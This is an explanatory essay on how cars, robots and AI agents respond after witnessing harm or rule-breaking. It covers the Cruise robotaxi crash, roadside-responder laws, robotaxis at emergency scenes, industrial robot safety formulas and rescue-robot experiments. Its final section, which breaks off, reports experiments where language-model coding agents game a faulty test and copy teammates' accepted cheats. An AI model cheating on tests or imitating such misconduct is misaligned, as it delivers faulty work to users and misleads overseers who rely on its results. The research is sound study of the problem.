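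Cruise's argument about human reaction times was stronger. Exponent noted that drivers typically take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that stopping from the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The Nissan hit the woman only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Some drivers would not have seen that first impact because of glare or the pillar beside the windshield, and others would have seen it and not reacted. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would likely have hit her too.

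The conclusion holds for most of that range, but not all of it. A driver who responds in 2.0 seconds starts braking at −0.9 seconds, just before Exponent's deadline of −0.78 seconds. The slowest driver in the range starts braking after hitting her. Exponent also gives a range of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for hazards that drivers expect. Someone who had been watching the woman since she got stuck might respond that fast, and would then start braking between −1.8 and −1.3 seconds, at least half a second before the deadline. Noticing the earlier triggers would therefore have helped even a driver who did not slow down for them.

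A similar problem affects Exponent's statement that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. A reaction within 2.1 seconds would have met the −0.78 deadline, which a computer should normally be able to do. The blacked-out passages may contain a reason for the statement, but the published figures do not support it. Exponent itself listed the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

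A human driver is also a poor benchmark for this robotaxi. Glare or windshield pillars might keep a person from seeing the impact, but the robotaxi had tracked the woman for 35 seconds and recorded the Nissan hitting her. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, accepting the robotaxi's confident acceleration toward a pedestrian as the skill of a capable machine, then excusing its late braking because a human would have been no faster. Companies often promote driverless cars for their all-round sensors and quick reactions, so it is fair to ask what this one did with the information it had.

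Hindsight still limits what the case can show, because the calculation above starts from a crash in which the woman landed in the right lane. A fairer test is whether slowing down would have been sensible even if she had fallen to the left. At −2.9 seconds it would have been, since a driver had just hit someone and was swerving. At −4.8 seconds it is less clear, because braking firmly whenever a pedestrian's path crosses another car's would cause many needless stops. Not accelerating would be much less disruptive.

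### When pulling over was the wrong form of caution

The robotaxi's second failure began after it had stopped. Its left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after contact, and the car stopped at 1.78 seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and came to rest 8.8 seconds after first hitting her, with a rear tire on her legs.

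This maneuver was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that an automated driving system seeks after a fault or crash. The name is misleading because, as Koopman explains, the standard that defines the term requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which isn't necessarily the safest state available. A car stopped at the side of the road can meet the definition while a person is still underneath it.

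Cruise had programmed several responses to a collision. After a serious frontal impact with a person, the robotaxi was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side impact that the software rated as less severe, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop. In the last moments before contact, the robotaxi's body blocked its laser sensors' view of all of the woman except her raised leg. The software therefore had the wrong position for her, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

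The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even that choice should have kept it there. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of the lane, and the software did not treat the location as an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found no hardware breakdown or software fault that could have contributed. The damaging error was about where the woman was. The robotaxi had also failed to classify her as a pedestrian, but that made no difference after the crash because Cruise's collision system treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

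A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognize them. Her body's resistance made the wheels rotate unevenly, and the robotaxi stopped because the software registered this as a loss of driving capability. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults because a car that stops in a traffic lane can block the road or cause another crash. Cruise had faced months of complaints about robotaxis stopping in traffic lanes, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. But driving to the curb is only safe if the space around and under the car is clear, and after a collision with a person, it may not be.

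Staying still would have been the more cautious choice because it was easier to reverse. The robotaxi could still have pulled over after waiting ten seconds, but it could not undo the injury from dragging a person. Cruise's remote assistance workers connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for such help after a crash and move only once the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under the car, is unambiguous. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

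A release condition could have carried caution from the first half of the crash into the second. Suppose the Nissan's impact had triggered heightened caution, and the software had been required to locate the woman before returning to normal driving. The robotaxi lost continuous track of her at −2.0 seconds and never reliably located her again, so it would still have been in heightened caution when it stopped. It would then have had to wait for a person to check, whether the software recorded a frontal or a side impact.

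### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as a car pulling over after some collisions when it should stay where it is, particularly after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and selects the response. The company said the updated robotaxi would have remained stationary after hitting the woman.

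The recall did not address how the robotaxi drove before it hit the pedestrian. Its description of the remedy does not mention recognizing that two other road users are about to collide, or slowing down after they do. A robotaxi with the new software might have hit her at the same speed and then correctly stayed where it stopped.

NHTSA had opened a broader investigation on October 16, 2023, into whether Cruise's cars were exercising "appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway", much the same question it later asked about Waymo. NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2025), counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. It says the Cruise vehicle took avoiding action in all five, but does not assess the car's speed beforehand. NHTSA closed the investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating,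 though it acknowledged that the recall concerned behavior after a collision.

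## Driving past crash and emergency scenes

The Cruise robotaxi was alongside the Nissan when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Far more often, a car reaches a crash minutes later, when the wreck has stopped moving and police officers or paramedics may be walking in the road. Caution then mostly means not adding to the harm. Between 2019 and 2023, vehicles struck and killed more than 2,100 people who were stranded or working at US roadsides, according to Tefft, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Slow Down, Move Over Laws*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. AAA motor clubs help to fund the foundation, which is a research charity.

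### What drivers do

Tefft and colleagues surveyed 5,887 American drivers in the fall of 2025. More than 90 percent said they had moved over or slowed down the last time they came across a police car, tow truck or disabled vehicle on a highway shoulder.

Drivers recorded by traffic cameras took less care than that. In an earlier AAA Foundation report with the same main title, *Slow Down, Move Over Laws*, Benedick, De Leonardis and colleagues (2025) used highway cameras in a dozen states to follow 12,365 vehicles past 169 incident scenes. All approached in the lane next to the stopped vehicle. Tracking software counted a vehicle as moving over if at least a quarter of it entered the next lane, and as slowing down if it lost at least 20 percent of its speed. By these measures, 64 percent of drivers moved over or slowed down.

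Drivers slowed down much less often than they moved over. Fifty-five percent only moved over, 4 percent only slowed, and 5 percent did both. Even when the researchers counted any loss of speed above 10 percent as slowing, only 17 percent of drivers had slowed.

| Group | Vehicles observed | Moved over, slowed down or both |
|---|---|---|
| Passing police only | 2,483 | 66% |
| Passing a tow truck or road service vehicle only | 4,208 | 58% |
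| Passing several kinds of responder | 4,061 | 69% |
| Passenger vehicles, all scenes | 8,306 | 63% |
| Heavy trucks, all scenes | 2,984 | 70% |

Some drivers in the study's focus groups admitted to ignoring tow trucks because they assumed the operators were used to the risk. But the differences in the table are modest, and drivers at the same scene affect one another, so these figures are weaker evidence than a sample of thousands of vehicles would suggest. Focus group members often copied the car ahead, taking its lane change as a sign of a hazard they could not yet see.

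The cameras also could not show whether a driver had room to move over. Lack of room may excuse some of the 36 percent, but it does not explain why so few slowed down, since a driver who can't change lanes can usually still ease off the accelerator. Many in the focus groups said they were afraid of being hit from behind.

This is good evidence about how people pass a vehicle on the shoulder in free-flowing daylight traffic, but much weaker evidence about how they react to seeing someone get hurt. The scenes included breakdowns and traffic stops as well as collisions, and the researchers left out those where fire engines blocked several lanes, as often happens after a serious crash.

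### When attention to a crash makes driving worse

Reminding drivers of other people's deaths can cause more crashes. Starting in 2012, Texas displayed the year's running total of road deaths on electronic highway signs, but usually for only one week a month. Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen used that schedule as a natural experiment, comparing crashes on the same stretch of road, at the same hour and day of the week, in weeks with and without the message. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they estimate that displaying the message increased crashes over the next 10 kilometers by 4.5 percent. They found no clear increase on the roads leading up to the signs, or in the corresponding weeks before the campaign began.

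Hall and Madsen think death toll signs take up attention that drivers need for the road. The extra crashes all involved more than one vehicle, which is consistent with small lapses such as drifting out of a lane. The effect was worse when the death toll was high and the road was complicated. When the toll was low or the road was simple, the signs may have helped. Madsen said in the University of Toronto's *Highway death toll signs associated with more crashes, researchers find* that a sobering reminder becomes dangerous when a driver's attention is already fully occupied.

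A wreck on the shoulder is a real hazard that drivers need to notice, whereas a death toll warns them to be careful without identifying anything they could avoid. But people look at crashes for too long. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Psychological Solution Prevents Rubbernecking* describes an experiment in which 54 students wearing eye-tracking goggles drove a simulator past a severe roadside crash at 55 mph. When they could see the crash, they spent about 12 seconds looking toward the roadside, during which a car at that speed travels more than 900 feet. They spent about 4 seconds when a barrier hid the crash completely, but a barrier that hid only part of the scene made little difference.

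Rubbernecking also holds up traffic. Knoop, Hoogendoorn and Adams (2009), in *Capacity Reductions at Incidents Sites on Motorways*, studied 90 incidents on three-lane Dutch motorways. When an incident was on the shoulder or the opposite side of the road and every lane was open, the rate at which cars left the queue fell by 30 percent. The figure applies only to incidents that caused a jam, and few distractions on the opposite side did. Traffic counts also can't show whether drivers slowed out of caution or to stare. Still, drivers who slow for a crash on the far side of a barrier are rarely protecting anyone, and they create a queue that another driver can run into. The US Federal Highway Administration names both distraction and queues as causes of secondary crashes.

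A fright can impair driving too. Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss* summarizes a simulator experiment by Dariusz Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska in which a ball rolled in front of the car on a city street and a child ran out five seconds later. Drivers who had just avoided the ball were almost three times as likely to crash as drivers who faced only the child, even though a ball in the road is a standard warning that a child may follow. The researchers suggest that relief at escaping one danger briefly disrupts thinking. They found no such effect on an out-of-town course with different obstacles. The experiment tested drivers after their own narrow escape, so it is only a hint about how people drive after seeing a stranger get hurt.

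### American and British rules

South Carolina passed the first "Slow Down, Move Over" law in 1996, after a vehicle struck and killed a paramedic at a crash. Every US state now has one. The details vary, but drivers in the lane next to a protected vehicle must generally change lanes if they can, slow down, or do both.

Tefft and colleagues found that only 66 percent of drivers believed their state required any special action when passing a stopped police car, and 58 percent when passing a tow truck. Among drivers who knew of a law, over 90 percent knew about moving over but fewer than half knew about slowing down.

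The wording of a law can affect the compliance rate more than drivers' behavior does. In both the Florida and the Michigan videos, 43 percent of drivers neither moved over nor slowed. Florida requires drivers to do only one of the two, so Benedick and colleagues counted 57 percent of its drivers as compliant. Michigan requires both, and only 1 percent of its drivers complied. The study measured only what drivers did, so it does not establish how much safer either law makes people at the roadside.

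Rule 281 of the UK's Highway Code tells drivers to slow down and be ready to stop where police or traffic officers are working in the road. Rule 282 seems to conflict with this, because it tells drivers who pass an incident not to be distracted or slow down unnecessarily, which could cause congestion or another collision. But its example is an incident on the other side of a dual carriageway, where a barrier or strip of land separates the two directions.

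So the two countries disagree less than it seems. American laws address drivers about to pass within a few feet of a tow truck operator, while rule 282 mainly warns people whose only reason to slow down is curiosity. A designer could follow both by making the car's caution depend on whether its path comes near the people or wreckage, and whether a solid barrier separates them. Without a barrier, a car can swerve across, as one did on Venice Boulevard.

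### Whether to copy human drivers

Average human behavior is a poor target for a driverless car at these scenes. A car built to match the drivers in the AAA videos would pass more than a third of roadside workers without changing lanes or slowing noticeably. Yet over 90 percent of the drivers Tefft and colleagues surveyed said that people should move over or slow down.

Drivers' stated views on what they should do are a better guide, but an incomplete one. Among people who wrongly believed that their state's law required only moving over, fewer than one in four thought that drivers should also slow down. Slowing down usually causes little delay. A car that drops from 65 to 52 mph for a quarter of a mile loses about three and a half seconds. It also needs 36 percent less distance to brake to a stop, and would have 36 percent less kinetic energy if it hit someone who stepped out. A robotaxi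 should still start slowing early, because human drivers behind it need time to react to its brake lights.

Distraction is a weaker reason for a machine to ignore a crash than for a person. A person who looks at the shoulder stops looking at the road ahead, but a car with cameras and other sensors on every side can monitor both. The car also has no feeling of relief to recover from after a near miss. A screen that hides the wreck may therefore help human drivers but deprive an automated car of useful information. Designers should not turn the Highway Code's advice against being distracted, which is sound for people, into an instruction to disregard crashes.

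### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Driverless cars have had trouble with the more basic task of recognizing that they should not be at an emergency scene at all. In its July 8, 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) called the inability to detect emergency scenes and respond properly a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system is not good enough at something it needs to do. The agency also wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", rejecting the excuse that Cruise's chief executive had reportedly used in 2023.

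The letter describes several kinds of failure but gives no dates, places, company names or totals. It is good evidence that the regulator saw a recurring problem, but readers can't use it to estimate how often driverless cars mishandle emergency scenes.

NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and that it would use its enforcement powers against companies that did not address significant safety problems. It does not appear to have published the results of the meetings. In its announcement of the letter, NHTSA said it had begun drafting its first major safety guidance since 2017 for developers of automated vehicles.

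More incidents followed in the fall. On November 6, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, holding back cars while a crew cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a driverless Waymo that approached the stopped line, edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the Waymo stayed behind them with the other traffic.

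California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways that month, calling its robotaxis there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV cited the traffic break and three times when Waymos had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame.

Days later, Waymo filed two recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls affected 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes and was still working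 on a remedy for that problem. No public information links the recalls to the July meetings, and the freeway ban is a more obvious reason for them.

The November incident closest to third-party harm happened in Phoenix, where a Waymo drove through police tape into an active crash investigation near 17th Avenue and Glendale Avenue, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). Debris and roadwork are different because nobody there may have been hurt, but they require some of the same abilities from a car, such as detecting that people have closed a road and identifying where the closure begins.

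Human drivers take cues from one another. Someone who comes upon a line of stopped cars usually assumes that the people in front know something, as the drivers in the AAA focus groups did when the car ahead changed lanes. The Waymo on I-280 behaved more as if the line were an obstacle to get around. A designer could make a line of stopped cars beside flashing lights a trigger for caution, even before the car has identified why the traffic stopped.

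### Driving in and getting in the way

The July letter treats both driving through police tape and stopping in front of an ambulance as failures. The first shows too little caution and the second shows the wrong kind, and fixing one can easily make the other worse. If engineers respond to the Phoenix incident by making cars stop whenever they detect emergency lights, more cars will stop in the lanes that ambulances need. Making cars keep moving to avoid blocking ambulances will lead more of them to drive into emergency scenes.

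The solution is to consider where the car will stop when deciding whether to stop. Suppose a robotaxi turns onto a narrow street and sees a fire engine halfway down the block. At the corner, it can still take another route. Fifty yards later, it may be between two rows of parked cars with a second engine behind it, where stopping and continuing are both bad options. It should slow down at the corner and stay out of the street until there is a clear way through. The same preference for reversible actions would have kept the Cruise robotaxi where it was after its crash.

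A car already in the way needs to move, but only if it detects a route clear of people, hoses and wreckage. Otherwise, it should let the emergency crew decide. New California rules help by requiring companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

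Waymo's recall over hand signals seems to involve a different mistake, ending the extra caution too early. When an officer stops a car, the car should wait until the officer waves it on or has clearly stopped directing traffic. It should wait even if the intersection is empty, because the officer may be holding traffic for an ambulance that the car cannot detect.

### California's two-minute rule

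California also lets officials keep driverless cars away from a scene without relying on the cars to recognize it. Under the regulations, which the state approved in April 2026, a local emergency official can send companies an electronic message that marks an area as closed. This is called *emergency geofencing* because the closed area's boundary, or geofence, exists only on a digital map. Within two minutes of receiving the message, a company must direct its fleet to leave the area. No more of its driverless cars may enter until the incident is over, and the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the rule.

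The deadline appears to apply to the company's instruction. If so, a car stuck behind a fire engine could still be inside the area after two minutes without the company breaking the rule. Some of the new regulations took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in the rest.

An official order has advantages over a car's own judgment. The fire crew knows that a gas main is leaking or another engine is on its way, which a robotaxi's cameras could not detect. The order reaches cars several blocks away, while they can still take another route. It also has a simple release condition, because officials decide when the incident is over. A car that relied only on its own sensors might drive out of sight of the flashing lights, treat the danger as over and turn back toward the fire.

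The main weakness is delay, because somebody has to report the emergency and an official has to set a boundary and send it before the two minutes begin. At 25 mph, a car covers more than three-quarters of a mile in two minutes. No message from outside could have arrived in the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts in the Cruise crash. Many smaller crashes will probably never lead to an order.

A car ordered to leave must also find a safe way out. The shortest route may cross a fire hose or pass a paramedic kneeling in the road, and many driverless cars leaving at once could fill the street an arriving ambulance is using. The car has to recognize people and equipment, give them space and wait when the route is blocked. If its map shows that it must leave but an officer in front of it signals it to stop, it should normally obey the officer, who can see what is in the way.

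California's rule is therefore most useful for keeping distant cars away from long incidents, such as fires and major crash investigations. A car already beside a crash has to become cautious on its own, before any message arrives. A message can then extend that caution to a wider area and for longer, but a car should not treat the lack of a message as evidence that the road is safe.

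## Robots that see someone else at risk

Industrial robots already slow down and stop for people, under rules much more exact than those for drivers. These rules are meant to protect workers from the robot itself, but they are still a good starting point because a robot that calculates how much room to leave a person could also leave extra room after an accident nearby.

### How a robot decides how much room to leave

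Many robot arms that work without a fence around them use *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows as the person approaches and stops if they come too close. "Too close" means closer than the *protective separation distance*, the gap the arm needs in order to stop before contact even if the person keeps walking toward it. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, discuss the formula in detail. It adds up six distances:

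*Sp* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*

Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 m/s toward a worker who is moving at 1.6 m/s. The arm's control system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, braking at 2.5 m/s². The arm's figures are invented, but the worker's speed is the one the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) told designers in 2016 to assume if nothing measures how fast people are moving.

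| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sh* | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.4) | 0.96 m |
| *Sr* | How far the arm moves before it starts braking | 1 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| *Ss* | How far the arm moves while braking | 1² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m |
| *C* | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.10 m |
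| *Zd* | Possible error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.08 m |
| *Zr* | Possible error in the arm's position | Assumed | 0.02 m |
| *Sp* | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.56 m |

More than 60 percent of the total comes from the person's movement, so the assumed walking speed matters more here than brake quality.

Designers can also solve the formula for the highest safe speed at a given distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. With the numbers above, the arm may move at up to 0.5 m/s when the worker is 0.99 m away, and must have stopped by the time they are 0.52 m away.

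Some installations use a simpler version. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors two areas around the robot. The robot runs at its normal speed when both are empty and stops when someone enters the inner one. When someone is in the outer area, the robot slows in proportion to how far they have crossed it, so it runs at half speed when they are halfway across.

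The drawback is that robots stop when they don't need to. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute this to cautious assumptions, such as that a person keeps moving at a constant velocity. Their alternative also measures the person's acceleration and uses it to predict how close the person and robot will come if the robot has to stop. They wanted to keep the robot working, but acceleration also changes when something knocks a person sideways, so a robot that measures it might detect an accident sooner than one that uses velocity alone.

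ISO first published the distance formulas in a technical specification, which has less force than a full standard. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new rules and found that the formulas are now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, the 2025 standard for companies that install industrial robots. The annex is normative, so an installer who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

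### When another machine hurts someone

The formula includes the distance between a person and this robot but nothing about other machines. If a press crushes a worker's hand 4 meters from the robot arm in the example, the arm can continue at full speed because 4 meters is well over 1.56 meters.

That may be fine for the injured worker, whom the arm cannot reach, but it is less safe for the people who come to help. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.8 m in the 0.6 seconds the arm takes to stop, which raises the protective separation distance to 2.4 m. An arm still set for a walking pace starts slowing 0.84 m too late.

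The fix is easy once the robot has a signal that an accident has happened nearby. Its software could then assume that people move at 3 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. Under the formula, the arm would start to slow when a person was 2.4 m away and would be down to about half speed by 1.56 m. It would lose no time unless somebody came close, so a false alarm would cause little delay. This is the same idea as using more pessimistic limits in RSS beside a driver who has just hit someone.

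Under *power and force limiting*, a robot may bump into a worker as long as the contact stays below the force and pressure limits that the 2025 standard sets for 29 regions of the body. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, the standard distinguishes an impact from which the body part can recoil from one that clamps it in place. The limits for clamping are generally lower. A worker whom another machine has pinned cannot recoil, so a bump that the robot's software treats as harmless could exceed the clamping limit.

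These rules also cover only some robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes service robots that the public can approach, healthcare robots and the movement of robots on mobile platforms. The standard therefore doesn't cover a delivery cart in a hospital corridor, even though the cart is much more likely than a factory arm to encounter an emergency involving strangers.

### One emergency stop for several machines

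Factories can make one machine respond to an accident at another. An *emergency stop* is a control, usually a red button on a yellow background, that halts dangerous machinery with a single action. The button on one machine can also stop others, and engineers call the area it covers its *span of control*.

In Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023), Mark Eitzman, a safety manager at an engineering company, gives advice on choosing an emergency stop's span, meaning the machinery it shuts down. A span can cover part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines, and neighboring spans can overlap. Eitzman recommends considering how much of the machinery is visible, whether people could recognize a hazard by sight, noise or smell, how a stop would affect production, who is likely to be exposed to hazards, and what dangers adjacent equipment might add.

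A conveyor might feed heavy boxes to a robot that stacks them on pallets. If a worker's arm gets caught in the robot, a colleague can press the stop button, but if that stops only the robot, the conveyor will keep pushing boxes toward the trapped worker. For machines designed to work together, European Union machinery rules require stop controls that can also stop all related equipment "if its continued operation may be dangerous". That wording is harder to apply to unrelated machines that share a floor, and whether to link them is mostly a matter for the risk assessment.

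A shared emergency stop is the nearest industrial counterpart to caution triggered by someone else's accident. When someone presses the button after an accident at a robot, a conveyor that shares the stop also halts, even though it has no fault and has hurt nobody. The conveyor can't detect the accident, so a person has to see it, understand it and reach the button.

Stopping is also a much blunter response than slowing down, and it can be dangerous in itself. Cutting a machine's power at once may topple an unstable load, so engineers can choose a controlled stop that keeps the power on until the machine comes to rest. EU rules require an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Cruise's robotaxi created such a risk when it pulled over with a woman underneath.

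The release condition is stricter than any in driving. The button stays engaged until someone deliberately resets it. Resetting it must not restart the machine, only allow a separate command to do so, so someone has to decide twice that the danger is over.

A wide span protects more people, but it also halts more work with every false alarm and may stop a machine in an awkward position. A designer could partly avoid this trade-off by having machines inside the span stop, while those just outside it slow down and assume that people may be running. Resetting the button could then release both groups. Slowing is much less disruptive than stopping, so under the expected-harm rule it is worth doing over a larger area.

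### Winfield's rescue experiments

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) went further and had a robot try to prevent the harm. They start with a person walking toward a hole in the ground and a robot nearby. The robot predicts the result of each move it could make and rates the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
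|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. If its choice affects the person's safety, it picks the move that is least dangerous for them. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, bumping into the person to keep them out of the hole.

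Standing still is the most cautious action in the table, but it does nothing to protect the person, because the danger comes from the hole rather than the robot.

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 meters. The hole was a 60-centimeter square that existed only in software. One e-puck, A, was the rescuer. Another, H, stood in for the person and drove straight toward the hole, which it could not sense. But H turned away from nearby obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

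Twice a second, A's software simulated about 30 possible moves, each 10 seconds into the future, and predicted what would happen to both robots. H traveled about 70 centimeters in 10 seconds. The simulation assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed, which was not quite true, but the frequent updates kept the errors small.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was at risk, A left its route in every run, made H turn away, and then continued to its own goal. The paper does not give the number of runs in this trial. In the run it shows in detail, A detected the danger after about 4 seconds and reached H 1.6 seconds later.

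The last trial added another robot, H2, which was also heading for the hole. In 33 runs, A rescued both robots 3 times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times.

A often failed to reach either H or H2 because it dithered between them. Both started at the same distance from the hole, so A's predictions gave it no reason to prefer one. A also kept no memory of its last decision, so it wasn't committed to a choice once it started to move. Its successes were mostly luck, since small differences in where and when the robots started meant that A sometimes detected one danger first. It then went to that robot and occasionally had time for the other.

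Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable if the rule ranks people. But picking one robot to save at random and sticking with that choice doesn't require any ranking, and it would probably have saved at least one robot more often than dithering did.

A cautious robot can slow down for two people at once without deciding which of them matters more. It also needs to know much less than the rescuing robot, A, which had to predict where H was going and how H would react to being blocked. The rescue worked because H always turned away from obstacles, but a startled person might stop, stumble or step backward into the hole. A mistaken rescue can also injure someone who was never in danger.

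The conditions were also far easier than those in a factory. An external tracking system supplied the robots' positions, a laptop ran the simulations, and the researchers had programmed the layout of the arena in advance. A later project, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), used a similar method on a humanoid robot, with another humanoid in place of the person. In four experiments, the robot kept the other one from harm. Both projects support the claim that a robot can predict danger to someone else and act on the prediction, at least in a simple, known setting.

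Neither project was about caution, as one run in the 2014 paper shows. After failing to save either robot, A turned around and drove on to its goal as it normally would. That is harmless for an e-puck beside an imaginary hole. But a warehouse robot that did the same after two people had fallen through a floor would be driving across a floor that might give way, and into the path of anyone coming to help.

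### Robots as witnesses

A robot could also see someone deliberately hurt a person or damage another robot. Research on robot abuse is relevant, but it may measure how human witnesses react rather than how robots do. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of physical mistreatment of a spider-like robot, a two-legged one and a humanoid. They measured the viewers' anger, moral values and desired social distance. How human the robot looked affected whether viewers gave it moral consideration, and their values affected how they reasoned about it.

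These findings are about human onlookers and don't show how a robot would behave. They do suggest that a robot trained on human reactions may become more careful when the victim is a humanoid than when it is a spider-like machine. Designers should avoid this, because the danger to people nearby has little to do with the victim's shape. Someone swinging a metal bar at a robot may hit a bystander next, and the damaged robot may move unpredictably or have a leaking battery. A robot that sees the attack therefore has reason to keep its distance and alert a person, whether or not robots can be wronged.

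The same gap exists for accidents. Parma and colleagues' robot changes speed in response to how a person moves near it, and Winfield's changes course when it predicts an accident. Neither experiment tests whether a robot works more carefully after an accident between others has already happened. The parts for such a robot exist. A stop signal from a neighboring machine could trigger the extra caution, the distance formula could set the new speed, and a manual reset could end the caution. Experiments would have to show how well these parts work together.

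## Language-model agents that see another agent break a rule

Researchers have come closer to testing heightened caution directly in language-model agents than in robots. They show an agent that a teammate cheated and record what it does next. Most of these experiments involve broken rules in coding or office tasks, not injuries. The victim, if there is one, is a user who receives faulty code or a company that ends up breaking an environmental law. The experiments therefore test whether nearby misconduct makes an agent more or less careful, but they provide little evidence about how it would react to physical danger.

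Seeing another agent break a rule usually makes a language-model agent less careful. Many models copy the misconduct or ignore it, while a minority, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, report it and refuse to join in.

### How cheating spreads between coding agents

The largest body of evidence is Vaid's 17 experiments with the faulty programming test. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33 percent of those in teams of 4 and 16 cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

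Ninety-four percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the shared record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A single example raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra, both OpenAI models.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the next agent to see the rejected code still cheated in 59 of the 172 cases. In another, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. This cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96 to 68 percent.

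Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. One agent in each network was a planted cheater, 64 were planted honest agents, and no code carried an "accepted" label. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

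Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced that to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. In the 256-agent networks, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 percent without them.

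Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test whenever it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid tested only one, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The evidence is also narrower than the total of 20,111 agents makes it look, because four-fifths of them ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

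### Permission or method

An agent might copy a teammate's cheat for either of two reasons. An "accepted" label may work as permission, by showing that the people or software in charge tolerate cheating. Or the teammate's code may show the agent how to pass the faulty test, which every correct solution fails.

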